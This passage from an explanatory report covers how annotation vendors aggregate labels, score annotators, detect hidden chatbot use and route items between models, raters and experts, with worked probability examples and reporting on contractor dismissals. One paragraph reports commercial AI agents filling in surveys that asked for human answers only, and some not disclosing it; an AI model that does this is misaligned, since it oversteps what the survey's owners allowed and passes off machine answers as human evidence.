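When only A says "harmful", the probability that the response is harmful is 0.0135 / (0.0135 + 0.0405), or 25%. When only C says "harmful", it is 8%. The probability is higher in A's case because C, who disagrees with A there, often misses harmful responses. In the next round, C's estimated detection rate drops from 70% to 67%.

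The labels alone cannot rule out that every annotator has them backwards, so the starting estimate matters. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test for models that process sound and video, fixed the answers to its gold items and used each annotator's errors on them as the starting estimate. Its in-house experts had no such record, so their high initial weight was an assumption, set by a strong prior worth 50 observations.

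Dawid and Skene's method also ignores item difficulty, so an annotator who gets harder items can look less reliable. Item response theory, from educational testing, corrects for this. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the logistic function. A person with ability 2 gets 88% of items of difficulty 0 right, but only 50% of items of difficulty 2. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) estimated ability and difficulty from labels alone on six datasets. On most of them, the results closely tracked estimates made with the correct answers.

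All this works best when several people label each item and make their mistakes independently.

### Adding a classifier's prediction

A model can supply evidence when an item has only one or two labels. Raykar and colleagues proposed in 2010 using the content of items to help estimate both the true labels and the annotators' reliability. In the formula above, a classifier's prediction for each item replaces p(k), which is the same for every item. The classifier then trains on the revised probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

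If the classifier gives an 80% chance that the response flagged only by A is harmful, the combined probability rises from 25% to 57%. The votes are unchanged, but the item now counts slightly in A's favor and against B and C.

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, use a weighted average that works with any trained classifier and needs no repeated rounds:

probability of a label = (w_M p_M + Σ w_j p_j) / (w_M + Σ w_j)

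Here p_M is the classifier's probability for the label, and p_j expresses annotator j's vote as a probability. If annotators match the consensus 90% of the time on average, for example, a vote counts as a 90% probability for the chosen label. The annotator's weight depends on agreement with the others:

w_j = 1 − (1 − agreement with others) / (1 − accuracy of always guessing the commonest label)

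If the most common label is correct for half the items, an annotator who agrees with the others on 90% of items gets a weight of 0.8, and one who agrees on 50% gets 0. The classifier's weight, w_M, is the result of applying the same formula to its agreement with the majority vote, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item. An annotator's final score combines how often they match the consensus with the probability that the combined estimate assigns to their labels.

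Goh and colleagues tested this on photos with known labels, mostly using the weakest annotators. Each method ranked the consensus labels by how likely they were to be wrong. With an 88% accurate classifier, CROWDLAB's top 100 contained 17.8 times as many errors as a random sample would, compared with 13.3 times for Dawid and Skene's method and 6.3 times for plain agreement. When about 50 people had labeled each photo, plain agreement did just as well as CROWDLAB.

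Giving all annotators the same weight hardly hurt the results. Most of the gain came from using the classifier and accounting for the number of votes, not from rating individual annotators. A vendor can therefore get much better labels from such a system without a good measure of who is reliable.

### Language models as the reference

Some developers use language models as the standard for comparison. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web text, six people classified 1,150 documents by features such as subject and education level. Each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people, and the developers gave this as a reason to use models as reference annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while 165 crowd workers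 agreed with the coders less.

This pattern could mean that the models are more accurate than individual people, but it would also appear if the models just gave the most popular answer. If 70% of people prefer response A and the rest prefer B, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. That model would be a poor standard for judging the 30% who prefer B.

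Using several models helps less than it might seem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends treating each model as an annotator in Dawid and Skene's method when the models disagree a lot. But models that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites research showing that such correlated errors can reverse which label is the best estimate. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a project on how long everyday events last, researchers dropped two of six models as low-quality because their agreement scores were low, although disagreement alone can't show that a model was wrong.

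### Why copying the model gets the top score

Suppose a model is 85% accurate on yes-or-no items and a careful annotator is 95% accurate, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (0.95 × 0.85) + (0.05 × 0.15) = 81.5%

Someone who copies the model agrees with it every time and is right 85% of the time. Here are four annotators scored this way:

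| Annotator | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 85% |
| Careful | 95% | 81.5% |
| Less careful | 75% | 67.5% |
| Copies the model | 85% | 100% |

The score ranks the three annotators who work independently in the right order, so a vendor that tests it only on such annotators will conclude that it works. But the ranking fails when an annotator copies the model's labels. A vendor that requires 90% agreement would also reject the annotator who never makes a mistake.

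Out of 1,000 items, the careful annotator disagrees with the model on about 185 and is right on about 142 of those. So 77% of the answers that lower this annotator's score correct the model's mistakes, and those corrections are the main thing the developer is paying for.

Annotators can raise their agreement score by copying only some items. Each additional 10% of items that the careful annotator copies raises their agreement by 1.85 points, which a vendor watching the score would see as steady improvement, but lowers their accuracy by 1 point.

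Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve this, because it treats copied answers as independent. If the model, two copiers and the careful annotator label every item, the model's answer always wins the initial majority vote. The method then estimates that the model and both copiers are 100% accurate and that the careful annotator is 81.5% accurate. Those estimates produce the same answers in the next round, so the estimates don't change.

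Annotators may also have a reason to misreport what they think. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that honesty is not always a worker's best strategy when this method sets the weights, because a false report can raise the worker's expected weight.

Pre-filled labels cause the same problem even when annotators are honest. If most annotators accept the suggestions, the consensus moves toward the model's labels, the model appears more accurate, and a system like CROWDLAB gives it more weight. Annotators who change the suggestions then look less reliable. The same circularity raised the models' F1 scores in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, and here it also inflates the scores of annotators who accept suggestions.

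### When disagreement is an error

The examples so far assumed that every item has one right answer, but preference items often don't, so filtering by even an accurate score can remove legitimate views. Suppose 30% of raters prefer concise responses, the other 70% prefer detailed ones, and 40% of pairs set a concise response against a detailed one. The model always picks the detailed one. On the other pairs, all raters agree with the model 90% of the time. Raters who prefer detail then agree with the model on 94% of all pairs, and those who prefer concision on 54%. If the vendor drops everyone below 80%, the remaining raters will all favor detail, and the reward model will learn to predict a near-certain preference for it instead of a 70% one.

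Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, shows that Dawid and Skene's method can have a similar effect on real safety ratings. In one dataset, more than 100 people had rated each item as safe or unsafe. The method assigned more than 99% probability to a single answer for 98% of the items, even when many raters disagreed. Across this and a related dataset, it treated differences of opinion as incompetence, estimating that raters recognized unsafe items 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61%, which is close to guessing. Kohli acknowledges that the comparison doesn't prove the original split of votes was correct, but a developer who wants to know how divided people are should keep those votes.

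*Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists common causes of disagreement between raters, including formatting, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. None of these is an error in itself. But a rater who prefers landlord email A because they believe the invented law it cites is real records the same label as one who finds email B too blunt. The vendor needs raters' reasons as well as their choices to tell the mistake from the matter of taste.

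Some disagreement arises because annotators are inconsistent with themselves. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged pairs of responses both by scoring each response separately and by choosing between them. The same person's two judgments matched for only 60% of pairs. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of pairs the preference reversed. Few items caused strong disagreement between annotators in both formats, so a vendor can't simply set aside a fixed group of "ambiguous" items and treat dissent on the rest as error.

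### Gold items that the model gets wrong

Gold items can expose copying if the vendor chooses items the model gets wrong. On a random set, the copier in the earlier example scores 85% and the careful annotator 95%. On items the model gets wrong, the copier scores 0%, and the careful annotator still scores 95% if their errors are independent of the model's. In practice the careful annotator will probably do somewhat worse, since these items are often hard for people too.

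Liu, Cai and colleagues select items on which a reward model is most confident. These items are good for catching people who click at random, but an annotator who copies a model's answers will pass nearly all of them if that model is confident about the same items.

Finding the model's mistakes takes expert time, because experts have to label items without seeing the model's answers. To find 40 errors, they need to label about 267 items if the model is 85% accurate and 800 if it is 95% accurate. The items must also have clear enough answers that an expert's disagreement with the model is not just a matter of taste. The vendor also has to guess which model the annotators might copy, because a different model may get those items right. Mixing in items that the model gets right keeps annotators from learning to contradict it.

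### Comparing annotators only with unassisted labels

Another option is to compare annotators only with unassisted labels for the same items. Two careful annotators who are each 95% accurate agree 90.5% of the time, while the copier agrees with either of them 81.5% of the time. The careful annotator now ranks above the copier, provided that the people used for comparison worked without the model.

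The gap is much smaller for preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is then:

agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how clear-cut the choices are and how closely the two people's tastes match. If c is 0.8, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 90% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 82% of the time. If c is 0.3, they agree with the expert 65% and 62% of the time, a difference smaller than the sampling error with 200 audited items. On three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 audited labels per annotator. According to the paper, a company that can afford that many expert labels could have the experts do the annotation.

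One suggestion is to give annotators some items twice and check whether they answer the same way, which avoids comparing people with different tastes. If a careful annotator repeats their choice 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of items and picks randomly between two responses on the rest will repeat theirs 86% of the time. But the check detects carelessness only if careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent, as will someone who copies a model that gives the same answer each time.

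### Paying for what the model's answer doesn't contain

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how much their answers reveal about other people's answers. In a common version, annotators earn a bonus when they agree with a peer on the same item and pay a penalty when their answer to one item matches the peer's answer to a different item. Someone who marks everything "safe" matches a peer just as often on different items as on the same one, so the bonus and penalty cancel out.

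Two people who copy the same model can still earn a high score, because their answers vary from item to item and always match. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by comparing only items to which a model gave the same answer:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items with the same model label

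In the earlier example, suppose the true answer is "yes" for half of all items, and consider only the items that the model labeled "yes". The copier says "yes" to all of them. A careful peer says "yes" to 81.5% of them, so the copier agrees with that peer 81.5% of the time, whether their answers are for the same item or different items, and scores zero. Two careful annotators agree 90.5% of the time on the same item and 69.8% of the time on different items, for a score of about 0.21.

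To test the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured how often a real worker outscored a cheater, with 50% meaning no better than chance. On 10,461 preference questions, their method averaged 85%, compared with 68% for Dawid and Skene's method and 65% for simple agreement. The advantage was smaller on toxicity labels, where their method scored 91% and Dawid and Skene's scored 85%. When all the cheaters answered at random or favored one label, Dawid and Skene's method was often better.

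The score depends on the vendor sampling a model similar to the one annotators copy. After the researchers accounted for one set of a model's answers, a second set from the same model was still somewhat correlated with people's labels, but less than those labels were with each other. This is enough to expose simple copying, but someone who works out their own answer and then blends it with the model's might still outscore an honest annotator. The method also treats annotators as interchangeable, so a person with unusual but sincere preferences can score badly.

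A more accurate model makes it harder to distinguish careful annotators from someone who copies its every answer. If the model in the example were 95% accurate instead of 85%, the score for two careful annotators would fall from about 0.21 to 0.08, because the model's answers would already provide most of the information in theirs. The vendor would then need many more shared items to detect the difference.

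## Detecting low effort and unauthorized use of AI

Vendors need agreement scores on many shared items to detect someone who copies a model, so they also look for more direct signs that a person rushed, clicked at random or pasted in a chatbot's answer. None of these signs is proof, and a vendor that treats them as proof will dismiss some honest workers.

### What vendors and researchers look for

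Completion time is the simplest signal. A rater who chooses between two long emails after five seconds can't have read them. But speed is better at revealing careless clicking than use of a model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of researchers who collect data online, 28 of the 44 who had noticed crowd workers using language models named unusually fast work as a sign. However, in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), suspected model users took longer to fill in a survey, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that model users finish sooner.

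Task speed is harder to interpret when vendors set short time limits, because the limits push honest workers toward the speed that vendors treat as suspicious. In the survey by Communications Workers of America, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

An annotator who gives the same answer to every item probably isn't reading them. When several accounts submit nearly identical text, the annotators may have used the same model, or one person may be running all the accounts. Inconsistent answers from one annotator to an item shown twice can also point to carelessness.

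Software can also log keystrokes, pasted text and switches to another window. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who admitted using AI or repeatedly pasted in passages from elsewhere. Window switches alone were a poor guide because people leave a page for many reasons, and mouse clicks were no help.

Some vendors monitor the worker's whole computer. Mercor required a contractor whom 凤凰网 calls Katya to agree to install monitoring software before she could work for the company. She was unemployed and signed immediately. Such software can record much more than evidence of cheating. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Mercor faced at least seven class actions after a data breach that allegedly exposed screenshots of workers' computers. Plaintiffs also allege that the company shared monitoring data with its clients.

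Detecting AI use from writing style requires judgment. Two raters read the answers in Xu and Malkin's survey and mostly agreed about which ones looked machine-written. The logs had also flagged four in five of the people the raters suspected, but the raters accepted 11 other flagged participants as genuine. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Those 153 most often chose a relative or friend.

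Of the 46 suspects, 41 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, while nearly all the other participants came from Prolific, so the differences in speed and style may partly reflect two different groups of workers. Xu and Malkin also had no way to confirm who had used a model.

Text detectors estimate from a passage's wording whether a model wrote it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and they note that text written jointly by a person and a model is even harder to classify. Only 5 of the 44 researchers had used a detector. Detectors also can't reliably distinguish an answer that a model wrote from one whose grammar a model corrected, although a vendor may want to treat the two very differently.

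### How common hidden use is

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a text summarization task. The estimate is early and the task was well suited to models, so it is weak evidence of how often workers use them on other tasks today.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a model. Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so requiring a high approval rate did not screen out model users. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

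Self-reports are a poor substitute for these measurements. No Prolific participants admitted using a model, including those the logs had flagged. In another study, which both papers cite, 34% of Prolific participants said they used models for open-ended questions. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, because people may be more willing to admit to a habit than to using a model in the current survey.

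Velutharambath and colleagues ran their survey from August 2025 to March 2026. Of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen model use, a figure that rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience. This is the share of researchers who ever noticed it, not the share of answers that models wrote. (Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used AI to help fill it in, which the instructions did not forbid.)

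All these figures come from research platforms, and the rate on vendors' expert projects could be higher or lower. Those projects usually pay more and may monitor people more closely, but their tasks can take hours, which makes a shortcut more tempting.

Attempts to prevent model use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number of participants suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

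AI agents can now complete a whole survey without a person. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 trials. When the survey asked for human answers only, Claude refused in all 30 trials, and Perplexity's agent finished 7 of 30. Across all conditions, Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys and disclosed the use of AI in 61 of them, so asking whether AI was used was a good check. Newer agents may behave differently, and a person who copies a chatbot's answers by hand can still lie about it.

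### Spam on a Scale AI project

The problem predates the current expert market. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation of a Scale AI program that produced training data for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale was supposed to staff the program with subject experts, but internal documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning.

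A former manager of the review queue told Inc. that Scale did not verify degrees and once assigned 800 spammers to the team. Many spammers still got paid because there were too few people to catch them. Scale advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. In memos, Scale also called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers there too.

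Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. The documents and interviews show fairly clearly that Scale had a serious spam problem, but they don't show how much of the spam reached Google's models.

The person doing the work may also not be the person the vendor vetted. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for annotation platforms, including Prolific and Scale's Outlier. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in a rich country is worth more. Some sellers are scammers, and it is unclear how many accounts are actually transferred.

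### The dismissals on OpenAI projects

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published two reports on the contractors who help train OpenAI's models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information. They rate and criticize ChatGPT's responses, checking for flattery among other things.

Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which describes projects with more than ten thousand workers. Two of the three contractors said that people had been dismissed for using AI. One said this happens "all the time" and is almost the only thing that gets a person removed immediately. The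 same contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but there is no official count.

One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had found no joy in the job.

Other contractors review the work and try to catch people using AI. Their written instructions forbid GPTZero and every other detector because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI either, even Grammarly or a translation tool. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and they are supposed to judge the overall pattern, not a single clue. They must not tell the people they suspect which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

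Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask, "Is this AI?" One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. Those answers may be wrong, because the person asking already suspects AI, which may influence the replies, and the group may never find out who wrote the text.

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. A spokesperson said that the company's contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The statement doesn't cover what counts as confirmation or what Mercor does with work the person has already submitted. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the article excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

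A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described sabotaging the work by sometimes choosing responses at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

A simple calculation only partly supports that doubt. Suppose careful raters choose the better response 80% of the time. If 5% of raters choose at random, the overall figure falls to 78.5%. If that 5% always reverse the choice a careful rater would make, it falls to 77%. A saboteur therefore lowers the average twice as much as a rater who chooses at random, but a few saboteurs barely change it. When only one person rates a pair, however, no other rating offsets a reversed choice. Gold items can catch this behavior, but paste logs and text detectors can't, because the saboteur makes every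 choice personally.

### How many flagged submissions are innocent

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false accusations when most people are honest. Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 submissions. A test that catches 80% of machine-written work flags 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45, then 36% of the 125 flagged submissions were written by people.

In general:

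innocent share of flags = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + tb)

Here b is the share of submissions that are machine-written, t is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of other submissions that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on b, as the same test shows at different rates:

| Machine-written submissions | Correctly flagged per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 | Innocent share of flags |
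|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 8% | 64 | 46 | 42% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 84% | 672 | 8 | 1% |

The 8% and 84% rows use Xu and Malkin's estimates for Prolific and Mechanical Turk, respectively. The same flag is almost certainly correct on Mechanical Turk but correct only about half the time on Prolific. The better a vendor is at keeping cheaters out, the larger the share of its accusations that will be false.

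An honest worker's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each submission. If each submission has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, a worker who makes 20 submissions has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A vendor that dismisses workers after one flag would eventually lose most of its honest workforce.

Requiring a second, independent signal with the same error rates greatly reduces false positives. In the example with 1,000 submissions, both signals would flag 64 machine-written submissions and only about 2 human-written ones. However, 36 machine-written submissions would get through instead of 20.

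But many signals are not independent. A reviewer's sense of style and a text detector both respond to wording, so both may repeatedly flag a person who writes like a chatbot. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people have begun to use more of the words typical of model output, which makes such mistakes more likely. A record of pasted text is better corroboration because it doesn't depend on style. This supports the instruction to judge the overall pattern, provided that reviewers don't count several complaints about wording as separate evidence.

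### What happens to the people flagged

Academic researchers differ widely in how they respond to model use. Of the 44 who had seen it, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, 7 withheld payment and 13 took no action. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, suspected or not.

Commercial platforms can be harsher. In *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (Glassdoor, 2026), an anonymous Outlier contractor describes getting full marks in a quality review and an invitation to a more advanced project, after which Outlier permanently closed the account without warning. The notice listed four violations, including unauthorized automation and lip-syncing, although the project involved written text. This account is unverified, but other contractors have complained of sudden dismissals, and *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026)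 reports opaque dismissals among people training AI for large companies.

Workers whose accounts are closed can lose past earnings as well as future work. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* describes an earlier episode, unrelated to AI use, in which a workers' group said Amazon had locked at least dozens of people out of Mechanical Turk, including some who could not access money they had already earned.

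Workers' means of appeal vary by platform. The labor research project Fairwork (2025) holds that workers should be able to appeal decisions by managers and by AI systems, and that employers should avoid excessive surveillance. Only eight of the online work platforms it rated met its minimum standard for communication and for appeals against penalties such as deactivation. The 16 platforms rated (Workplace Insight, *Online gig economy is failing*) included general freelancing sites as well as data-labeling companies.

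Contracts can also limit workers' other options. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), reports that nondisclosure agreements routinely prevent content moderators and workers who handle sensitive data from reporting harm or seeking a remedy. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, cites a platform used by Google that made workers waive their right to collective legal action. In replies quoted by Silva, Appen pointed to higher pay rates and wellness services, while Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective" and stressed that its contributors are independent contractors who choose when to work. Neither quoted reply mentions a way to contest a dismissal.

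The rule on OpenAI projects against explaining suspicions is clearly meant to keep detection methods secret, but contractors can't rebut evidence they haven't seen. A vendor could protect its methods and still tell the contractor which submission is in question and let them explain how they wrote it. Someone who hasn't seen the first reviewer's verdict should then decide the appeal.

### Why companies provide AI drafts but forbid chatbots

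The dismissed Outlier contractor's job was to edit and improve AI-generated text, and Meta gave its annotators a button that produced a draft. AI assistance that is built into the job differs in three important ways from the chatbot use for which the same industry dismisses people, although the dismissals can seem hypocritical.

Unauthorized use of AI differs from pre-labeling first in whether the developer buying the data knows about it. Meta knew which answers had started from a model's draft, so it could allow for the draft's influence. If a contractor secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer, the vendor records it as a person's writing, and the developer can't correct for it. The developer also pays for work it didn't get. The listing that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour, while a developer can generate a chatbot's answer itself for very little money.

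The developer chooses the model that writes its drafts, but an annotator's own chatbot may come from a competitor and add that model's habits and mistakes to the data. Pasting material into an outside service also sends it to another company, which is a serious problem when the material is a ChatGPT user's private conversation.

How much unauthorized AI use harms a label depends mostly on what the label is meant to measure. A correct date for a court ruling is useful even if a model found it. But when the task is to decide whether a response flatters the user too much, the developer wants to know how a person reacts to it. A contractor who asks ChatGPT to choose between two ChatGPT responses gives OpenAI the model's preference labeled as human feedback. Even if the contractor would have made the same choice, the label is no longer independent evidence of what a person prefers.

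Researchers draw similar distinctions. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when crowd workers may use language models. Of the 120 who answered, 61 described situations where some help is acceptable, most often polishing grammar. Another 40 mentioned studies in which workers could use models freely, such as research on how people work with AI. Only 14 said using them is never acceptable.

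The rules on AI use are hardest to follow for grammar help. Labelbox's grammar checker offers annotators rewordings from a model, while reviewers on OpenAI projects aren't allowed to use even Grammarly. Contractors who move between vendors can't infer the rule from common practice, so each project has to specify which tools they may use and for what.

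## Deciding which items go to a model, a rater or an expert

Routing means deciding whether a model, an ordinary annotator or an expert labels each item. Developers who want a person's own judgment can rarely afford it for every item, let alone an expert's. Jain and colleagues got their most accurate fact-checking labels by accepting a model's confident verdicts and sending the remaining items to people.

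### When a costlier judge is worth the price

A costlier judge is worth paying for when:

(error rate of cheaper judge − error rate of costlier judge) × cost of a wrong label > extra price

Suppose a wrong label costs the developer $10. For a certain pair of responses, a model's label costs 1 cent and has a 20% chance of being wrong, a rater's costs 50 cents and has a 10% chance, and an expert's costs $3 and has a 5% chance. The rater is the best choice for this pair, because moving from the model to the rater avoids $1 of expected loss for an extra 49 cents, while moving from the rater to the expert avoids only another 50 cents of loss for an extra $2.50.

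Whether to pay for a more expensive judge depends on how much better that judge would do, so an item's difficulty alone doesn't justify the expense. For example, if the choice between two landlord emails is a matter of taste, a lawyer may judge it no better than a cheaper rater.

Few developers can say what a wrong label costs them, but they can set a budget. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, describe how the retailer Wayfair decides whether a photo can be a product's main image. The photo must meet 11 rules, such as having no added text. A small Gemini model can answer directly or reason first, or the photo can go to a person. A small network, trained on 6,550 labeled examples, predicts how likely each version of the model is to be right. The system pays for reasoning only if:

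predicted accuracy with reasoning − predicted accuracy without it > λ × extra cost

During training, λ rises when the system exceeds its budget and falls when it stays under it. Photos go to a person if the network predicts that both versions will fail or has low confidence in both.

On 1,405 test photos, the direct version was right 68.0% of the time and the reasoning version 69.3%. The router sent 21.7% of photos to people and reached 82.8% overall, counting every human decision as correct. Sending the same share to people at random would have given about 76%. A simpler rule based on the model's reported confidence did nearly as well, reaching 82.0% with 20.0% sent to people, so the trained router mainly reduced spending on reasoning.

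### Signs that a label may be wrong

The most common signal is the model's confidence. A program can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, or ask the model how sure it is. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, compared the two with small Qwen models. On logic puzzles, a system that sent a fast model's doubtful answers to people saved 44% of the cost of all-expert labeling when it used word probabilities, but only 1% when it used stated confidence. (The researchers priced an expert's answer as if it were 32,768 words or word fragments of model output, so real savings could be quite different.)

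Another signal is disagreement between models. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) sends items to people when two models disagree and shows them both outputs, which should anchor them less than a single suggestion would. But if both models make the same mistake, nobody reviews the item.

Disagreement among raters is harder to act on, because it may be a difference of taste that an expert can't settle. For preferences, a model can also estimate how much people would disagree. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a method that shows a model a few labels from each of several annotators, has it predict an answer in the style of each, and combines the predictions.

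Vendors can also route items by subject or expected difficulty, but a model often assigns those tags. When people checked 500 items for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they agreed with the model's subject category on 96.2% of them, but with its tag for whether the choice was objective on only 87.4%. A vendor that used such tags to send "objective" items to models would misroute a fair number.

All these signals need calibration against labels from people. If a model's confidence is 90% on a group of items, about 90% of its labels there should be right. This has to hold within each subject as well as on average. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give an extreme example in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group and always right but unsure on another. The router then sends the second group to experts, whose labels change nothing, and sends them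 few or no items from the first. They propose having experts label a small sample, comparing the model's stated uncertainty with its actual error rate in each group, and adjusting the scores.

### Setting the threshold

Candès and colleagues also give a way to choose the confidence level below which experts take over:

1. Experts label a random sample of items.
2. For each possible threshold, the program counts the sampled items that the model would have labeled wrongly, as a share of the whole sample.
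3. It adds a margin for sampling error. For 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.645 standard errors.
4. It lets the model label as many items as possible while this upper limit stays within the permitted error. Experts label the rest.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 5% and, at some threshold, the model would get 40 of 1,000 sampled items wrong. The estimated error rate is 4% and the margin is 1.02 points, so the upper limit is 5.02%, slightly too high for the threshold to pass. With the same error rate in a sample of 4,000, the upper limit would be 4.5%, and the threshold would pass.

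Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyzed a procedure modeled on commercial systems such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth. They found that the number of human labels needed for checking can grow with the inverse square of the permitted error rate, so lowering that rate from 5% to 1% could require 25 times as many. But even a poor model can label some items reliably if the system can identify them.

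Zeng and colleagues use two thresholds, one between a fast model and a reasoning model and another between the reasoning model and people. Their guarantee and the one from Candès and colleagues both treat the expert's label as correct. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) points out that the guarantee from Candès and colleagues applies to the dataset as a whole. A dataset can meet a 5% error limit even if half the labels in one subject are wrong, as long as that subject makes up only a tenth of the items and the other labels are right.

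### How Skywork labeled 26 million pairs

The system behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* is the best-documented large system for preference data. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by models, and the existing labels were unreliable. Models first recorded the pairs' task categories, whether each choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want, and a guideline for judging it.

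In the first stage, people checked a "gold" set of pairs and models labeled a larger "silver" set. Because annotators could consult models, many gold labels are model-assisted. The developers then repeated this cycle eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, the program looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool, taking more where the reward model had done badly.
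3. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answered several times, and the program combined the answers.
4. The new labels joined the silver set, and people added more gold labels.

In step 2, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. The number of similar pairs to retrieve is:

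k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A wrong prediction therefore adds eight new pairs, a correct one with low confidence (p = 0.6) adds four, and a correct one with high confidence (p = 0.9) adds one.

The first stage covered about a million pairs, and people verified fewer than 500,000 of them. The true number may be much lower, since fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

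The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, even with a probability of 0.51, the pair could skip relabeling. Otherwise, language models judged it with gold examples in the prompt. The developers also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone, and kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. They ended up with 26 million pairs.

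An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on those pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6.

### What the people contributed

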